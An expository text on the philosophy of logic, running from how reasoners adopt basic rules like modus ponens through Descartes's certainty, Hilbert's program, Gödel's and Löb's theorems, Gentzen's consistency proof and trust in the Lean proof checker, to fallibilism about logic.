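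This allows people who have part of a basic rule to adopt the rest. Suppose that Irene reasons by modus ponens, but only with conditionals that have no further conditional inside them. She believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining, then if the hall is locked, the picnic is off. She can't yet conclude that if the hall is locked, the picnic is off. We now tell her that, for any two sentences, if the first is true and the conditional joining them is true, then the second is true. She reasons:

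1. "It is raining" is true, and "if it is raining, then if the hall is locked, the picnic is off" is true.
2. If both of those sentences are true, then "if the hall is locked, the picnic is off" is true.
3. So "if the hall is locked, the picnic is off" is true.
4. So if the hall is locked, the picnic is off.

Line 2 has a conditional in quotation marks, but its own "then" part is only the claim that a certain sentence is true, so Irene's limited rule takes her to line 3. After many examples she learns to go straight to the conclusion, and she then has the full rule. Nava argues that there is no smallest version of modus ponens that a learner must have, because a varied enough collection of cases will do.

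This also answers much of Boghossian and Wright's argument. Irene can use her existing understanding of "if" to draw a new conclusion from a statement containing "if". Nava adds that the argument applies to fewer words than Boghossian and Wright thought, since we can state the rules for "not" without using "not".

People can also lose a rule gradually. A logician who wants to stop applying universal instantiation to names like "Satan" can check each inference after she makes it and reject the unwanted ones until the habit fades. She must apply the general instruction "reject all such inferences" to particular cases, but the new restriction allows this because those cases are her own inferences, which certainly exist.

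Nava accepts Kripke's point that someone who can't use universal instantiation at all could not adopt the rule. He thinks this is no objection to anti-exceptionalism, because nobody has proposed giving up every use of universal instantiation. That seems right. When he considers whether practice on some cases of a rule would teach a person the rest, he acknowledges that how well his account describes actual learning is a question for psychologists.

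*Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, proposes that Kripke's man lacks the concept "all" and could acquire it through a game of seeking and finding, an idea from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In a simple version, one player says that all the marbles in a bag are red, the other picks any marble, and the first loses if it isn't red. Anyone who learns to play has learned to apply a universal claim to a case. But he has learned this by playing, not by accepting a rule, so the proposal is closer to the coach's solution than to adoption in Birman's sense.

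### Being unavoidable and being correct

Boghossian and Wright don't conclude that modus ponens and universal instantiation must be correct just because, as Kripke's man suggests, we can't teach anyone a rule without relying on them. They say that their own argument about testing a logic does nothing to explain how we know that these rules are sound, if we do know it.

Being able to adopt a rule also doesn't show that the rule is correct. McGee thought that modus ponens fails for some conditionals that contain other conditionals. Irene would learn the full rule in the same way whether or not he was right.

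The rules for "true" are a clearer example. To apply a rule about sentences, as Irene did, we have to go from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and back again. Nava therefore counts these two steps among the basic rules, along with modus ponens and universal instantiation. But in classical logic, using these two steps without restriction leads to a contradiction. If the sentence "this sentence is not true" is true, then what it says is the case, so it isn't true. If it isn't true, then what it says is the case, so it is true.

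If unavoidable rules were correct in every case, the paradox would prove that classical logic is wrong. Some logicians do revise classical logic in response, while others limit the rules for "true". It would be surprising if we could settle their dispute by finding out which rules people need in order to learn others.

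## What certainty remains possible

Even rules that nobody can do without may lead to contradictions, as the rules for "true" do in classical logic. The French philosopher René Descartes wanted beliefs that carried no such risk, so in his *Meditations* (1641) he resolved to accept only what he had no reason to doubt, not even a far-fetched one.

### Descartes and the deceiver

Descartes tested his beliefs by imagining that a powerful deceiver had made his mind. Even then he could not be wrong in thinking that he existed, since nobody can deceive a person who isn't there. He perceived this truth "clearly and distinctly", and suggested as a general rule that whatever he perceived in that way was true. But "two and three make five" seemed just as clear, and the deceiver might have given him a mind that went wrong even about sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*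 compares such a mind to a defective calculator. If we learn that a calculator is faulty, we distrust all its answers, even if we haven't found a mistake in any of them.

Descartes tried to remove this doubt in two steps:

1. From premises that he perceived clearly and distinctly, he argued that a perfect God exists and made him.
2. A perfect God would not give him a mind that was forced to accept falsehoods. Descartes could not help accepting what he perceived clearly and distinctly, so all of it must be true.

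Descartes used God's existence to show that clear perceptions are true. Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian, objected that we can be sure that God exists only because we perceive it clearly, so we must first be sure that clear perceptions are true. If Descartes accepted the premises of his proof of God because he already accepted that clear perceptions are true, his argument is premise-circular.

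Most scholars now think Descartes did not argue in this way. Some read him as holding that a few clear truths, including the premises about God, were never open to doubt. But one of those premises is that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, and it is hard to see why a deceiver could mislead us about the sum of two and three but not about that. Others think Descartes accepted the premises because nobody can help accepting a clear truth while attending to it. On this reading he didn't need the general rule, but the doubt returns as soon as his attention wanders, and it covers his proof of God along with everything else.

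Lex Newman and Alan Nelson suggest that Descartes expected to overcome this last problem by practice. After enough meditation, God's existence would become as evident to him as his own, and he could no longer make sense of the idea of a deceiver. Even if that happened, it would show only that he had become unable to doubt, and a deceiver could have arranged that too. He can still be certain of his own existence, or, as Bertrand Russell thought, only that there are thoughts, but he has to reason to get from there to anything else.

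### Hilbert's plan for mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test, because if people are certain of anything beyond their own minds, it is surely simple arithmetic. But around 1900, mathematicians found contradictions in the principles that some of them had used to reason about infinite collections. David Hilbert wanted a proof that no such contradictions could arise again.

He had already proved geometry consistent, meaning free of contradictions, by interpreting points as pairs of numbers. Any contradiction in geometry would then produce one in the theory of real numbers. But this proof was relative, because it moved the question to another theory. For arithmetic there seemed to be nothing more basic to move it to. When Hilbert sketched a direct proof, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré accused him of using mathematical induction to justify mathematical induction. (Despite its name,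 this is a deductive rule. If 0 has a property, and each number that has it passes it on to the next, then every number has it.)

In the early 1920s Hilbert proposed a way round the difficulty. Mathematicians would write their axioms and proofs in an exact symbolic language, so that every proof became a finite string of symbols. They would then show, by reasoning only about such strings, that no proof ends in a contradiction. Hilbert called this reasoning "finitary" because it never treats an infinite collection as complete. If the plan worked, mathematicians could reason freely about the infinite, having used only the safest part of mathematics to prove the rest consistent.

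*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) explains the easiest consistency proof, for a simple arithmetic without the words "all" and "some". We can calculate whether any sentence of this theory, such as "5 + 7 = 2 × 6", is true. All the axioms are true, and modus ponens, the only rule, leads from true sentences to true ones. So nobody can prove a false sentence in the theory, such as "0 is not equal to 0". Even this argument relies on the truth-table proof of modus ponens, which is rule-circular.

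Consistency is much harder to prove for systems that use "all" and "some". Hilbert's method was to replace these words in a given proof with particular numbers, starting with 0 and correcting any guess that made an axiom false. Each correction can spoil an earlier one, so he also needed to prove that the corrections always end. In 1928 he announced that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved the consistency of arithmetic, but von Neumann soon found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

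The philosopher William Tait later argued that finitary reasoning is "indubitable" in Descartes's sense, because all non-trivial reasoning about numbers presupposes it. If he is right, finitary reasoning is a hinge in Wittgenstein's sense, but that does not make it correct.

### Gödel's second theorem

In 1930 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel discovered that arithmetic cannot vouch even for itself. His second incompleteness theorem concerns any theory F that meets three conditions:

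- We can check mechanically whether a sentence is an axiom of F and whether a step follows its rules.
- F contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, including some mathematical induction.
- F is consistent.

Logicians say that F "proves" a sentence when there is a derivation of it from F's axioms by F's rules. The theorem is that F does not prove the sentence that expresses F's own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* outlines the proof, which goes roughly as follows:

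1. Assign a number to every formula and every derivation, so that claims about what F proves become claims about numbers, which we can express in F.
2. Construct a sentence G for which F proves "G if and only if F does not prove G".
3. Suppose that F proves G. Checking a derivation is a calculation that we can carry out in F, so F also proves "F proves G". By line 2, F then proves "not G", which makes it inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
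4. F contains enough arithmetic for us to carry out the reasoning of line 3 inside it. So F proves "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G", and by line 2 it proves "if F is consistent, then G".
5. If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G by modus ponens, and by line 3 it would be inconsistent.

Line 4 works only if the formula for "F proves" behaves as we expect. If we instead count a sentence as proved only when no derivation of its negation has a smaller number, we can prove in F that F is "consistent", but only because we have built the answer into the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert would probably have rejected such definitions. The same article reports that, since about 1934, nearly everyone has agreed that the finitary methods of Hilbert's school can all be carried out in ordinary arithmetic. If so, those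 methods can't prove that arithmetic is consistent.

Losing a proof in F of F's own consistency matters less than it seems, because such a proof would not reassure a mathematician who doubted that F was consistent. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Gödel showed that if F contains enough arithmetic, such a proof would in fact mean that F is inconsistent.

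In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result, that F can prove "if F proves S, then S is true" only for sentences S that F already proves. Let S be "0 = 1". Since F proves that 0 is not 1, the claim "if F proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that F is consistent. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this claim only if it also proves that 0 = 1, so a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's theorem. Most people who use arithmetic trust that any sentence it proves is true, including sentences nobody has proved yet. Löb's theorem means that they cannot prove this in general within arithmetic itself.

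Sergei Artemov thinks logicians gave up on Hilbert's program too quickly. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he argues that Hilbert needed to show only of each derivation that it doesn't end in a contradiction, and didn't need to prove a single sentence covering all of them. Artemov gives a procedure that, for any derivation, produces a proof in arithmetic that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction, and he shows in arithmetic that the procedure works. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the result to set theory and agrees that nobody can turn it into a proof of the single sentence, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The result is a real mathematical discovery, but it doesn't help someone who doubts that arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic were inconsistent,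 it would prove of every derivation that it didn't end in a contradiction, including the ones that did.

### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936 by assuming something that arithmetic doesn't prove. Like Hilbert, he used a procedure that simplifies derivations step by step. He gave each derivation a "weight" that falls at every step, and to show that the procedure always ends, he assumed that no series of falling weights can go on for ever.

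The principle is obvious for whole numbers, since anyone who counts down from 1,000 must stop by 0. Zach extends it to pairs of numbers, comparing the first numbers and using the second only to break ties. We can go down from (2, 1) to (1, 5,000), because 1 is less than 2, then count down to (1, 0) and drop to (0, 1,000,000). The second number can jump as high as we like, but only when the first one falls, which can happen only twice, so the series must end. The same reasoning works for triples, quadruples and so on.

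Mathematicians measure the length of such orderings by infinite numbers called ordinals. The ordinary whole numbers have length ω, pairs of them have length ω², and triples have length ω³. Gentzen's weights need an ordering of length ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Gentzen later showed that arithmetic proves his principle for every ordinal below ε₀, but by Gödel's theorem it can't prove the principle for ε₀ itself.

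Gentzen called his principle "indisputable", while Tait argued that finitary reasoning is far too weak to establish it. Poincaré's complaint does not apply to the proof, because Gentzen applied the stronger principle only to statements we can check by calculation, whereas ordinary arithmetic allows mathematical induction on statements of any complexity. The proof therefore gives anyone who finds the principle evident a reason to think arithmetic is consistent. But someone who seriously doubted arithmetic would have little reason to trust a principle that goes beyond it.

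### What a proof checker leaves to trust

Mathematicians can now have a computer program, such as the widely used Lean, check their proofs line by line. Most of Lean's software helps people construct proofs, and *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains why nobody has to trust that part. If that software produces an invalid proof, a small core program called the kernel will reject it. To believe a theorem that Lean has accepted, we need to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it and Lean's axioms. We also need to check that the symbolic statement means what we intended.

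Programs that check proofs can contain errors. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that the developers of the proof assistant Lean introduced some errors into its kernel, the part that checks proofs, when they extended it for Lean 4. Carneiro wrote a second checker, which takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original and can check Lean's whole mathematical library. The new checker is written in Lean so that people can use Lean to prove that it follows the rules of Lean's theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they can't prove in Lean that the theory is consistent unless it is inconsistent.

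Carneiro had earlier proved that Lean's theory is consistent *if* a strong version of set theory is. This version extends the standard axioms, ZFC, by assuming infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. While working on the new checker, Carneiro found a mistake in a technical part of that proof. The consistency result still holds because it can be proved another way.

A consistent theory can still prove false statements. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that we can add to ZFC the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, but its new axiom is false. A relative consistency proof for Lean therefore leaves open whether its theorems are true. Bresolin and Mamino close much of this gap by proving that Lean and a strong set theory have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.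 A person who accepts that set theory can accept what Lean proves about numbers, but the proof gives no reason to accept the set theory itself.

### What Gödel's theorem does not show

Gödel's theorem concerns only what we can derive inside a given theory. It does not rule out a convincing argument from outside the theory that arithmetic is consistent, so it does not by itself make arithmetic doubtful, although some people conclude that it does. Most mathematicians would say that arithmetic is consistent because its axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules preserve truth. This argument is circular in a way, since it uses mathematical induction on the length of derivations, but people had the same reasons to accept it before 1930 as they have now. Mathematicians have also used these axioms for over a century without anyone deriving a contradiction, which is inductive evidence that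 they are consistent.

The record is some evidence because it could have turned out differently. In 1932 the American logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Two other logicians later proved the system inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem does not settle the dispute between theories of justification. A foundationalist can say that the axioms of arithmetic are evident, a coherentist can say that they fit everything else we know, and a reliabilist can say that we came to accept them by a reliable process. None of them needs arithmetic to prove its own consistency. Only Hilbert's hope of securing all of mathematics from a small, certain part of it depended on such a proof.

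### Justified without being certain

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word "fallibilism" in the late nineteenth century. It now usually refers to the view that a belief can be well justified without being certain. Hilbert's announcement in 1928 is a good example. He had reasonable grounds for thinking that two outstanding mathematicians had solved the problem, but they hadn't.

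Nearly all philosophers today are fallibilists in some sense, and few think Descartes's standard for knowledge is sensible. Fallibilism answers the sceptical argument that our beliefs are unjustified because we might be wrong, but it doesn't answer Hume's. The counter-inductivist wants to know why our expectation that the next loaf will nourish us is any better than his expectation that it won't, and admitting that we could be mistaken doesn't give him a reason.

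Haack argues that fallibilism extends to logic, because people can be wrong even about truths that could not have been otherwise. "It is raining or it isn't" cannot be false, but a person can mistake some other sentence for a logical truth, as users of modus morons do. Long proofs carry a more ordinary risk, because even a careful mathematician's small chance of error at each step adds up over thousands of them.

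Probability theory seems to forbid this modesty, because in its standard form every logical truth has a probability of 1. Suppose a formula with 20 different letters is true in all 1,048,576 rows of its truth-table. A student who has checked half the rows and is 95 per cent confident that the formula is true in every row is being sensible, but she breaks the rules of probability, which describe an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence at once. We can try to treat her doubt as an ordinary factual one, such as whether a computer would find a false row if it checked the rest, but the computer's answer depends on the same logical fact that she is unsure about.

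Certainty is harder to replace with probability when the doubt is about the rules of logic. Bayesian updating can never lower a probability of 1, so a person who gave classical logic that probability could not follow Quine in letting evidence count against it. She could instead give 90 per cent to classical logic and 10 per cent to a logic like McGee's, in which modus ponens fails for some conditionals that contain other conditionals. To work out what each logic implies, she can use modus ponens for simple conditionals, which both logics accept, while doubting it for the others. She can't calculate how likely it is that all her logic is wrong, because the calculation would rely on some of it.
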